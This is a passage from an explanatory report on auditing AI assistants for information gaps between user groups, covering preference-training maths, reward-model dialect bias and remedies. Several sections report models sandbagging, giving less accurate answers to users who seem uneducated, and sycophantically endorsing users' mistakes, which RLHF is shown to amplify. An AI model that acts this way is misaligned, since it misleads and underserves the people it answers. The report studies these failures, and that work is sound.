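The 0.07 difference may not be a response to who the users were. Group B's short questions may be vaguer than group A's, or cover subjects the assistant knows less about. To check, the auditor can take a sample of real questions from both groups, remove anything that identifies the user, and turn each question into matched prompts, one with a cue for each group. If the answers don't differ between the matched prompts, the categories were probably too broad, or something else in the original conversations caused the difference.

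Outside auditors may struggle to get the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections contain more casual conversations. In a pilot, Anthropic collected aggregate data for three outside research groups, which designed their own studies. An auditor could ask a company for the numbers in the table above in the same way, without reading anyone's messages.

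### How adjustment can hide an injustice

Question style is a mediator, and the assistant controls how much it leaves out when a question is short. If the people who ask short questions need the same facts, the low scores on those questions are a fault in the assistant. A developer who adjusted for question style and reported a gap of 0.07 would then be wrong to attribute the other 0.09 to the users. If the assistant answered each group's short questions as well as it answers that group's detailed ones, the averages would be 0.90 and 0.85, and the gap would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 without any user writing differently.

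The assistant may also have influenced how people ask. Someone who got curt or patronising answers earlier may have stopped adding detail. Adjusting for question style would then attribute the assistant's influence to the users' own choices. Similarly, adjusting for participation in the lung cancer consultations could hide the effect of a doctor's manner.

Adding more categories can make the problem worse. If the auditor sorts questions by whether they leave out the verb "to be", the audit will attribute the failures of Amazon's shopping assistant to how customers asked. The part of the gap attributed to unequal answers shrinks, but customers whose dialects drop the verb get the same poor service as before. An auditor should adjust for differences in what people need to know, such as those due to the medicine they take, but be much more reluctant to adjust for wording that may itself cause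 the assistant to treat them worse.

Adjustment can also exaggerate unequal treatment. For example, the few members of group B who ask detailed questions may mostly have complicated illnesses, while almost everyone in group A asks detailed questions. An audit that matched users on how detailed their questions are would then compare hard cases in group B with ordinary ones in group A. For these reasons, an audit report should give the total gap first, then the part attributed to differences in what users ask and the part attributed to unequal treatment, and list every factor used in the adjustment.

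### What averages over a million conversations can show

The largest published data on how people's prompts relate to the answers they get come from Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed one million Claude conversations from November 2025. They had Claude estimate the years of education needed to understand the user's prompts and Claude's responses, then averaged each estimate by country and by US state. The two averages correlated at r = 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. They write that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers "only when users input sophisticated prompts".

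This fits Xu and colleagues' finding on less technical wording. But years of education measure reading level, so the correlation can't show that people in some countries got fewer facts.

The correlation between national averages for prompts and responses can't show how Claude treats individuals, because the mix of subjects could produce much of it. Software requests averaged 13.8 years for both prompts and responses, while requests about managing personal life averaged 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for responses. If Claude answered every software request at 13.8 and every personal one at 9.4, regardless of who asked or how they wrote, the national averages would still rise and fall together. A country where 60% of requests were about software and the rest were personal would average 11.9 for prompts and 12.0 for responses, while one with 20% software requests would average 10.0 and 10.3.

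Relationships between averages can even change direction with the size of the areas compared. In the same data, Appel and colleagues found that countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates. They suggest that people in more educated countries attempt harder tasks. US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher success rates, but this link was no longer significant after they controlled for other factors. Neither comparison shows whether a particular user would get a better answer by writing differently. That would require data on individual conversations, and an experiment that changes the wording but keeps the request the same would be needed to establish that the wording is the cause.

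*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) came closer to comparing users with similar requests, using individual conversations from February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Comparing users within the same narrowly defined task reduced the difference to about 3 points, so the choice of task seems to explain part of it. With further controls for model, country and type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

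Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions. But early users may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before February. Following the same people from their first conversation would help separate learning from these other explanations. The success measure is also a weak guide to how informative an answer is, because Claude could count an answer as successful even if it left out a fact the user didn't know to ask about. If experience teaches people to get more from Claude, newcomers get less partly because nobody has shown them how to ask.

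### Different models or different treatment by one model

Two users may also get unequal answers because they are using different models. Health researchers faced the same problem when comparing patients who saw different doctors. Bao, Fox and Escarce (2007), in *Socioeconomic and Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Discussion of Cancer Screening*, used surveys of 5,978 patients aged 50 to 80 and their 191 primary care doctors in Southern California. Patients reported whether their doctor had ever discussed certain screening tests for bowel, breast and prostate cancer with them. The researchers first estimated the overall differences between patients, then added a separate term for each doctor to compare patients of the same doctor.

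Better-educated patients were more likely to have discussed all three kinds of screening, and most of this gap arose because the same doctors discussed screening less with their less-educated patients. Differences by income were less consistent and arose mainly because richer and poorer patients saw different doctors. Bao and colleagues conclude that doctors need to communicate better with their less-educated patients, while the income gap may call for improving care at practices in poorer areas.

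An auditor can divide a gap between groups of users in the same way, with models in place of doctors. Suppose a paid model has a fact recall of 0.90 for everyone and a free one has 0.70 for everyone. If 60% of group A's conversations use the paid model and 20% of group B's do, the groups average 0.82 and 0.74. The whole gap of 0.08 comes from which model each group uses, so a matched-prompt test of either model would find no difference between the groups. If both groups used the same model and its answers to the same questions had different fact recall for each group, the gap would lie within the model.

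Differences between models can be large. In tests by Young and Matthews, the same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings, whereas changing the patient's race or sex changed that rate by at most about ten percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on than with it off. An auditor should therefore record the exact model and settings behind each answer, as well as whether the user pays.

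Users' own choices add to the difference. Anthropic found that paying users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. So a gap between programmers and students could arise even among people with the same subscription.

A gap between models can be unfair, since a person on a free plan may need a drug warning as much as a paying user does. The gap can also result from how a company's software chooses a model for each user. The software might send short questions to a cheaper model, or give an adult the under-18 version of ChatGPT because of when they log on. It may then treat users unequally even if each model treats all its own users alike. The auditor can detect this by sending matched prompts through the finished product, with automatic model selection switched on, and comparing both which model answers and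 what it tells the user.

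## How preference training creates or reduces gaps

Once an auditor has traced a gap to the model itself, the developer needs to know which stage of training caused it. Preference training could widen a gap, because raters can often tell something about who is asking and may prefer different answers for different people. It could also narrow a gap left over from pretraining, if raters want everyone to get the full answer.

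### From raters' choices to the assistant's answers

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that raters prefer the first:

P(raters prefer answer 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores that fits the raters' choices:

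r₁ − r₂ = ln(share preferring answer 1 ÷ share preferring answer 2)

Only differences in score between answers to the same prompt matter here. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change nothing.

The training software then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, but penalises it for moving far from the model it started as. For a choice between two answers, let *p* be the probability that the starting model gives answer 1, and *q* the probability after tuning. The software looks for the *q* that maximises:

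q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ − β × [q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

The first two terms are the average score. The bracket measures how far the tuned model has moved, and β sets how heavily that counts against it. At the maximum, the slope with respect to *q* is zero, which gives:

tuned odds = starting odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β)

The odds are the probability of answer 1 divided by the probability of answer 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the same result for any number of answers, though its β is the inverse of the β used here.

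Suppose raters compare a full answer with a short one that omits several facts. They prefer the short answer 60% of the time when the prompt suggests that the user has little schooling, and 35% of the time otherwise. The short answer's score minus the full answer's is ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.405 in the first case and ln(35 ÷ 65) = −0.619 in the second. If the starting model gives every user each answer half the time and β is 0.2, the tuned model's odds of giving the short answer are exp(0.405 ÷ 0.2) = 7.6 in the first case and exp(−0.619 ÷ 0.2) = 0.045 in the second. It therefore gives the short answer about 88% of the time to users who seem to have little schooling, and about 4% of the time to everyone else.

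A smaller β lets the model move further and produces a larger gap:

| β | Short answers when the prompt suggests little schooling | Short answers otherwise | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 47 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 4% | 84 |

Real training only approximates this formula, because companies have limited data and stop before the model reaches the ideal solution. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the short answer only 1% of the time, the same preference for short answers would raise the rate to about 7%.

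The formula can also shrink a gap. Suppose a pretrained model gives the short answer to 50% of users with little schooling and 20% of others, and raters ignore schooling. If raters prefer the short answer 35% of the time, tuning lowers the model's rates to about 4% and 1%. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the model's rates rise to 88% and 65%. The gap still narrows, from 30 points to 23, but by levelling down, since both groups now get the short answer more often.

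### Guessing what a user can handle

A rater who reads that a user left school at 15 may choose the shorter answer out of kindness. To test this, researchers would have to show raters the same two answers with different details about the user. The available evidence comes from models' answers, which can't show how raters chose.

In the best-known early example, a 2022 paper, Perez and colleagues put biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions. They reported that models answered less accurately for the uneducated users, and suggested that a model may do worse when the user seems unable to check its work, a behavior they called sandbagging. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) repeated the test with other models and reasoning questions. Both kinds of biography lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, with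 no significant difference between them.

The failed replication suggests that the effect is not general, though it doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, since the models and questions differed. The MIT study is consistent with this, since only one of its three models refused less educated foreign users more often.

### Agreeing with a user's mistakes

There is better evidence that raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choice. With the other features equal, raters somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was among the features that best predicted their choices. Raters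 also tended to prefer truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) weakens the case. It re-examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The answers that raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and confirming a correct belief doesn't deprive the user of anything.

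Shapira and colleagues studied responses to mistaken users. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one produced more agreement with the mistake on those prompts and less on the rest. A model tuned with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher-scoring answers, also agreed with mistakes more often than it did before that training.

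An assistant that endorses a mistake leaves out the correction, which may be the fact the user most needs. Someone who writes that antibiotics will clear up their flu is therefore at more risk of missing the correction than someone who asks whether they will. If one group of users states mistaken beliefs more often, it will receive fewer corrections even if raters treat every group alike. None of these studies compared groups of users, so this difference between groups is an inference. An auditor could test for it by putting the same mistaken belief in matched prompts and including the correction in the fact checklist.

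### Scoring answers in dialect

Reward models can also be less accurate at ranking answers in some dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used programs to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. The share of prompts on which a model scored the better answer higher fell by an average of 4 percentage points after the conversion. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

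All 17 reward models also scored standard English answers above the same answers converted into dialect, even when the prompt was in dialect. On text written by people, nine scored the dialect versions higher, six scored the standard English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The conversion programs may explain part of this contrast, because students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of one program's output at only about 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, so they also don't closely resemble what reward models normally score.

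A preference for replying in standard English doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gets less information. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because a reward model that recognises good answers less often is less useful for training. But Mire and colleagues converted both the prompts and the answers into dialect. Most assistants reply in standard English, so the most relevant test would pair a question in dialect with two standard English answers. Their accuracy comparison doesn't include that test.

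Results for newer reward models are less consistent. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them reasoning problems in standard and African American English, with the same correct answer after both versions. Scores were slightly higher with standard English for problems about algorithms and slightly higher with African American English for logic and planning. In one family of reward models, the average preference switched from standard English to African American English after instruction tuning.

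The score differences Yang measured can't show whether a tuned assistant would answer the two groups differently, because they compare the same answer under two prompts. Training uses the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so if every answer to a question in dialect scored half a point lower, the assistant would still learn the same thing.

Yang also provides evidence that dialect gaps begin before preference training. Nine pretrained models predicted the text of problems less well in African American English than in standard English. After instruction tuning, models from the same families were about 3 percentage points less accurate on problems in the dialect, while random typing errors and translation into other languages each lowered accuracy by at most about 1.2 points. A dialect gap seen after preference training could therefore have existed before it. Yang trained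 no models, so the study can't show how much each training stage contributes to the gap.

### Rewarding caution

Raters might also prefer a referral or refusal for users who seem vulnerable. Companies may ask them to in their guidelines, at least for teenagers. There is very little direct evidence that this happens to other groups.

Mire and colleagues give two examples that point in opposite directions. One prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results. A reward model gave the higher score to an answer recommending a professional when the answers were in standard English, but to an offer to look at the results when they were in dialect. Another prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. A different reward model gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer in standard English, but to a bare refusal in dialect. Only the answers changed dialect, while the prompts stayed the same,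 so these examples can't show more caution towards a particular group of users.

### A model that learned to answer groups differently

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether a reward model can create a gap. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They first had Skywork, a public reward model, score the same answer to both prompts in each pair. In 69% of the race comparisons, the answer scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person. In 74% of the gender comparisons, it scored higher when the prompt mentioned a man.

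Most of this difference was a constant bonus of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts, which has no effect on training. But an answer also scored higher under the prompt it had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This smaller bonus affects training because it rewards the assistant for tailoring answers to the group named in the prompt.

The researchers then tuned a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people, so that it started with as little bias as possible. At that point it treated the groups similarly but was not very helpful. Next, they used reinforcement learning to raise its Skywork scores on prompts where race or gender should make no difference, such as a request for cooking instructions. The model's scores rose on other prompts too, but its answers to the two groups grew further apart. Three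 AI judges gave it lower marks for keeping the substance and tone the same, assuming the same ability, and avoiding unrequested remarks about identity.

Such a difference can remove information from an answer. In one example, a white user and a Black user each asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The white user's answer recommended paying off high-interest debt and taking an employer's matching pension contributions. The Black user's answer omitted both and instead recommended community organisations and Black mentors. Both answers also cited doubtful-looking statistics. The researchers had trained this model with an extra penalty for answering the two versions of a question differently, and the penalty didn't prevent the problem here, although a single pair of answers could differ by chance.

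The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can create a gap, since the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. But each judge saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other group. The judges didn't count facts, and their agreement was low (an average kappa of 0.26). The starting model was also unusually even-handed, so the experiment can't show what the same training would do to a model that already had a gap.

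### OpenAI's study of names

The main evidence that preference training reduces bias comes from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the research behind OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*. The study used names as the user cue. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually because its memory had stored it. The researchers took 1.1 million real prompts in English, sorted most of them into 66 tasks such as writing a cover letter or identifying medical symptoms, and sent them to six models with different names attached. The names suggested a gender and, in some tests, one of four racial or ethnic groups.

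The conference version of the paper (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a name changes what the user learns. The prompt asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. About half of the answers to Ashley were about early childhood education, compared with 5% of the answers to Anthony. An engineering student called Ashley would often have got a useless answer. The effect disappeared when the prompt asked for "some" projects instead of five.

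To measure stereotypes, the researchers used GPT-4o as an annotator. They gave it two answers to the same prompt and had it judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. They hid which answer had gone to whom, because the annotator labelled almost any difference as harmful when told. They also subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. For example, if Mary and John are each told to become nurses half the time, chance will produce as many reversed pairs as stereotyped ones, and the score will be zero.

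Human raters checked samples of these judgements. The annotator's scores correlated with the human average at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.75 for those about Asian people, 0.67 for those about Black people and only 0.34 for those about Hispanic people. The results on gender are therefore the most reliable.

Harmful gender stereotypes were rare overall but most common when users asked for a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from memory as when it came from the user's standing instructions.

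The researchers also tested four of the models as they were before reinforcement learning, using 19 sets of prompts, mostly for tasks that had shown bias. The final models' rates of harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth of the earlier versions' rates (a slope of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.24), and the rates fell in every task tested. In one example, the prompt was "44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told one named Anthony that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

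The fall is large and consistent, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of it. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other measures after the first stage of tuning may have contributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo also received an instruction, along with the name, to ignore the user's profile unless it was directly relevant. A model that had become better at following instructions would show less bias in that test even if its associations with names had not changed.

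### Why fewer stereotypes don't prove equal information

The annotator looked for stereotypes and had instructions to ignore minor differences. If Mary and John both ask about warfarin and only John's answer warns against ibuprofen, neither answer contains a stereotype. A model could omit that warning for every user named Mary and still get a perfect score.

The study's finding that answer quality did not differ between users with different names is more relevant. It is based on GPT-4o rating GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness. But these ratings are for the final model, so they can't show whether training reduced a gap in quality. They are also averaged over tasks as different as poems and computer code, which could hide a gap in medical answers.

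A separate comparison of GPT-4o mini's answers found small differences that could affect informativeness. When the annotator compared pairs of answers, it picked the one for the female name as simpler in language 52.1% of the time and as more concise 51.3% of the time. It picked the one for the male name as having extra context 51.4% of the time and more specific examples 51.3% of the time. With no difference, each figure would be 50%. The figures are averages over 100,000 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the differences may not matter to users. The annotator's judgements of simple language also had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's.

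The Meta experiment shows that one kind of bias can fall while another grows. Demir and colleagues also tested their models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stereotype score on BBQ was lower than at the start, although its written answers to different groups had become less alike. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer.

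*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested the hypothetical decisions language models make about people based only on how they speak. The models' explicit statements about African Americans were fairly positive, but their judgements of people who used African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. Human feedback training didn't reduce this prejudice, and could widen the difference between what models stated openly and how they judged speakers. The study covers judgements about people rather than answers to them, but it gives auditors a reason not to assume that a model trained to avoid offensive statements about a group serves that group equally well.

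### What would settle the question

Preference training can probably both create and reduce gaps, depending on what raters reward and how the model starts out. The published comparisons of models before and after such training measured different things:

| Study | Difference between prompts | What the researchers measured | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Male or female name | Harmful stereotypes | Fell to about a fifth |
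| Demir and colleagues | Stated race or gender | Consistency of written answers | Got worse |
| Shapira and colleagues | None between groups | Agreement with users' mistakes | Rose |

None of these studies counted the facts users received or varied users' education. The results on stereotypes and consistency may differ because OpenAI's models went through full commercial training, while the Meta model learned from one reward model with no other safeguards. Neither result is an estimate of how preference training affects informativeness.

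An experiment to settle the question should start with the raters. Researchers would show them the same question and the same two answers, one fuller than the other, and randomly vary whether the user seems to have left school early or to have a degree. The difference in how often raters choose the short answer would directly measure their guesses about users. Suppose they chose it 55% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Under the formula with β at 0.2, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give the short one 73% of the time to the first group and 50% to the second. Detecting a 5-point difference between raters' choices would take roughly 1,600 independent comparisons for each group.

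The researchers would then train two copies of one starting model, the first on choices by raters who saw the user cue and the second on choices by raters who saw the same questions and answers without it. For dialect, the second set of raters would read a standard English version of the question. Both copies would still receive the original prompts during training. The researchers should repeat each training run several times, because one run may create or remove a gap by chance.

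Finally, they would give the starting model and both tuned copies new matched prompts and compare fact recall for each group. If the gap grew only in the first copy, the raters' response to the cue would be the likely cause. If it grew in both, the researchers would have to look for another cause, such as associations the reward model learned in its own pretraining. If it shrank in both and recall rose for every group, preference training would have reduced the gap by raising recall most for the group that started lower.

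A cheaper, related study could use existing data to check whether people with less schooling choose shorter answers for themselves. Public preference datasets rarely record who the raters were, but *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes one that does, called PRISM. Its raters judged answers in their own conversations, so their choices would be better evidence of what they want than a stranger's guess.

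The full experiment is affordable with a small model, since each of the Meta training runs took about 30 hours on three graphics processors. However, a result from a small model might not apply to a commercial assistant. Companies are in a better position because they can keep copies of their models from each stage of training. OpenAI has compared four of its models before and after reinforcement learning. Scoring those versions' answers against fact checklists would show how the gap changed, without new training.

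## Correcting unjust gaps and checking the correction

A developer can try to correct an unjust gap by changing the assistant's instructions, the question that reaches the model, how the assistant handles a conversation, or the model's training. Writing an instruction takes minutes, while retraining is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to try the quicker remedies first. Any of these changes can close a gap by telling some users less instead of telling others more, or can remove differences that users need, so measuring the gap again is not enough to check a correction.

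### Telling the assistant to ignore identity

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues told three open-weight models to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". They compared 18 identities that varied in education, religion, race, employment, age and gender, using four benchmarks. TruthfulQA pairs a true answer with a plausible false one, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions. AmbigQA requires every reasonable reading of an ambiguous question and an answer for each, and StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

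Personalization bias, the average distance of the identities' scores from their mean, fell by 11% on TruthfulQA, 73% on MMLU-Pro and 10% on AmbigQA, but rose by 32% on StrongReject. Almost all of the MMLU-Pro drop came from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose bias fell from 4.5 percentage points to 0.6, while the other two models' bias hardly changed.

The effect also depended on how users described themselves. When a user wrote "I was born in 1985", Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by 2.1 points without the instruction and by less than 0.1 with it. When a user wrote "I am interning at a company", accuracy changed by 0.8 points with or without the instruction.

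Telling an assistant to ignore identity is also wrong whenever identity matters, such as when a user who is about to start warfarin mentions that she is pregnant. Telling the assistant what to include avoids this problem. In the smoking audit, doing so added three facts to both the answer for the teenager and the answer for the lung specialist.

### Answering a neutral version of the question

Zhang and colleagues developed a more elaborate remedy, identity-robust generation, which removes irrelevant identity terms before the model answers. For example, if a user mentions being a high school student and then asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the method would remove the reference to being a high school student.

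1. A program searches the message for terms that describe identity, such as "high school student" and "Jewish males".
2. A language model decides whether removing each term would change the information needed for a correct answer. If it is unsure, it keeps the term.
3. The model deletes the irrelevant terms, here the remark about high school, and the assistant answers what remains.
4. If the developer wants personalised answers, a model adapts the presentation for a high school student, with instructions to leave the content alone.
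5. A final check compares the adapted answer with the neutral one. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

The researchers chose this design after testing whether a user's identity changes what a model knows or only how it answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is true. The best probes were right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity. The accuracy of the model's own answers varied more, by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. The model therefore seems to have the knowledge whoever asks, and the user's identity affects whether the model uses it in its answer.

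This suggests that a developer can correct such a gap without teaching the model anything new. But the experiment covers one model choosing between two answers, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it writes. Also, 3.8 points is the gap between the best and worst of 18 identities. On average, an identity's score was only 0.9 points from the mean.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced personalization bias by 77% on average across the three models and four benchmarks. Bias fell in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, though the average reduction is closer to 69% if the twelve are weighted equally. In ten of the twelve, bias was already below one percentage point before the correction.

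A large reduction is also partly built into the method. If the rewriting works, almost every user sends the model the same question, so the scores should be almost the same. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and judged 98.8% correct. In one mistake, the model deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The scores are better evidence that the method is useful. Averaged over the 18 identities, Llama's scores on all four benchmarks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its scores when users gave no identity. So the method didn't equalise users by making answers worse overall, although an average could hide a loss for one or two identities.

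Separating content from presentation also seems to help. The researchers adapted answers for a user with a high school education and one with a PhD. Simply instructing the model to adapt its style changed the reading level but increased bias on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA. When they started from the neutral answer and used the final check, the reading level still differed substantially and bias stayed low.

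The method can't correct a gap caused by dialect, spelling or earlier conversation, because it detects only explicit identity terms. A developer could add a step that rewrites every question in standard English, but rewriting can change the request, as some of the approved rewrites in the MIRA benchmark did. Removing identity terms also doesn't help a user whose question is too short to show what they need.

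Judging relevance is harder for advice than for benchmark questions with fixed answers. A carpenter's job is irrelevant to most medical questions, but a carpenter starting warfarin should be warned about cuts at work. If the relevance check removes any mention of the job, the carpenter will get the same answer as other users, but it will be less useful to them.

### What happened when patients learned to ask more

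Some gaps arise because one group asks fewer questions, as in the lung cancer consultations that Gordon and colleagues recorded. Health researchers have tried to narrow such gaps by giving patients a list of possible questions, or a coach who helps them prepare. In trials, this help led patients to ask more questions, but there is much less evidence that they learned more.

Cochrane's *Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require* reviewed 33 randomised trials with 8,244 patients. In the pooled results, patients who had help before a consultation asked more questions, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. If the numbers of questions followed a bell curve, the average patient who had help would ask more questions than about 61% of those without it. Satisfaction rose by only 0.09 standard deviations. The review found no gain in knowledge,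 and the estimate was negative (−0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.94 to 0.25).

A later review, *Question prompt list intervention for patients with advanced cancer* (2024), found a larger effect on the number of questions, 0.73 standard deviations. However, the trials varied widely, and anxiety and quality of life did not improve.

Giving patients a list of questions to ask may work as well as also coaching them. Brown, Butow and colleagues (1999), in *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, randomly assigned 60 patients in Sydney to an ordinary consultation, a sheet of 17 common questions, or the sheet plus coaching. The doctors endorsed the sheet and went through its topics towards the end of the visit. Patients asked a median of 8.5 questions in ordinary consultations, 15 with the sheet, and 13 with the sheet and coaching. The difference between the three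 groups was not statistically significant, but patients with a sheet, coached or not, asked significantly more questions than those without one.

More questions don't always bring more information. *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology* summarises a 2004 trial by Butow and colleagues in which a preparation package led cancer patients to ask more questions, mainly about their prognosis, but their doctors gave no more items of critical information than other doctors did. Another review, *Question prompt lists in health consultations*, found some evidence that doctors do give more information, and concluded that a prompt list may achieve this if the doctor endorses it and the patient receives it just before the visit.

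The content of the questions probably matters more than their number. In *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information* (2011), two actors describing the same symptoms of depression visited the same 18 family doctors in Sydney, who did not know which patients were actors. One actor asked what the options were, what their benefits and harms were, and how likely each was. Doctors scored 21.4 for the treatment information they gave this actor and 16.6 for what they gave the other. The gap can't be due to differences between doctors, but the actors may have differed in other ways that affected the scores.

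Coaching can also widen a gap if it helps the better-served group more. Cegala and Post (2006), in *On Addressing Racial and Ethnic Health Disparities*, found that only one of 27 studies of communication training had compared its effects across racial or ethnic groups. In that study, and in their own reanalysis of other data, the training worked better for white patients than for non-white patients.

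Two later trials studied communication with Black patients. *Randomized trial of a question prompt list to increase patient active participation* (Eggly, Hamel and colleagues, 2017) included 114 Black patients and 18 non-Black oncologists in Detroit. A booklet of questions increased patients' participation. Adding a coach lowered patients' ratings of the oncologist's communication, perhaps because coached patients expected more. The trial had no white patients, so it can't show whether the booklet narrowed a gap between Black and white patients.

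*Addressing multilevel barriers to clinical trial participation among Black and White men* tested a communication intervention with both groups. Black men who received it rated their participation higher than Black men who had usual care (4.14 against 3.74), while white men who received it rated theirs lower than white men who had usual care (4.11 against 4.43). With only 44 patients and wide variation between them, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they were real, the gap between the groups would have narrowed partly because the intervention lowered white men's ratings.

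### Giving more to people who ask less

A developer can change the assistant so that it volunteers the essential facts instead of relying on users to ask more questions. For someone starting warfarin, the kinds of medical detail that Xu and colleagues check for would include why the drug causes bleeding, how much bleeding is an emergency, when blood tests are due, and what can happen if they take ibuprofen.

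Sometimes the assistant can't tell which facts are essential without knowing more. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a Qwen3 model answered multiple-choice medical questions, first with limited information about each patient and then with all of it. Accuracy rose from 58% to 86% on one question set and from 69% to 91% on another. The model could not ask the patient anything, so these gains are roughly the most it could have achieved by asking. People who describe their situation in less detail may lose a similar amount of accuracy if an assistant never asks for more.

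In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested a simple way to make assistants ask users for missing information. They added to the prompt a list of six areas of the user's life, including health, deadlines, dependants and past attempts at the same thing, each marked as unknown. Five models then advised ten invented people in 30 situations. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, for example, a heart condition could make ordinary advice dangerous.

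With the list, models identified about twice as many relevant gaps in their knowledge, according to an AI judge. Harmful advice became less common in all five models, falling from 19.0% to 3.7% of answers for Llama 3.3 but only from 14.3% to 10.3% for Qwen3. When the models also had memories of the user, the list lowered the usefulness of the first answer by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Litvak and Liu report that the models made up this loss in their second answer, after receiving replies to their questions.

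Without the list, models with facts about the user in memory recognised fewer gaps than models without such facts. They also made things up in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, compared with 1% or less without memory. An assistant that has stored a few details about someone's schooling may therefore be more likely to guess instead of asking.

The experiment didn't compare groups of users, so it can't show that asking users questions narrows a gap. The researchers also supplied an answer to every question that the invented profile covered, whereas people who ask little may not reply either. An assistant should therefore normally give the essential facts before asking its question, so that a user who leaves after one message still has them.

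The assistant can also offer detail in layers, giving a short answer followed by a list of further topics the user can open. This accommodates people who want less detail, but it can recreate the gap. On the warfarin checklist, the four essential facts are worth 8 points in total and the six useful ones 6 points. Suppose everyone sees the essential facts, and 70% of group A but only 30% of group B open the rest. Average fact recall would be (8 + 0.7 × 6) ÷ 14 = 0.87 for group A and (8 + 0.3 × 6) ÷ 14 = 0.70 for group B.

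That gap may be acceptable if the second layer is clearly labeled, because users then know what they are skipping. It would not be acceptable if the second layer contained the ibuprofen warning, since 70% of group B would miss it. Developers should record how often each group opens the second layer and keep essential facts in the first.

### What personalised summaries gained and cost

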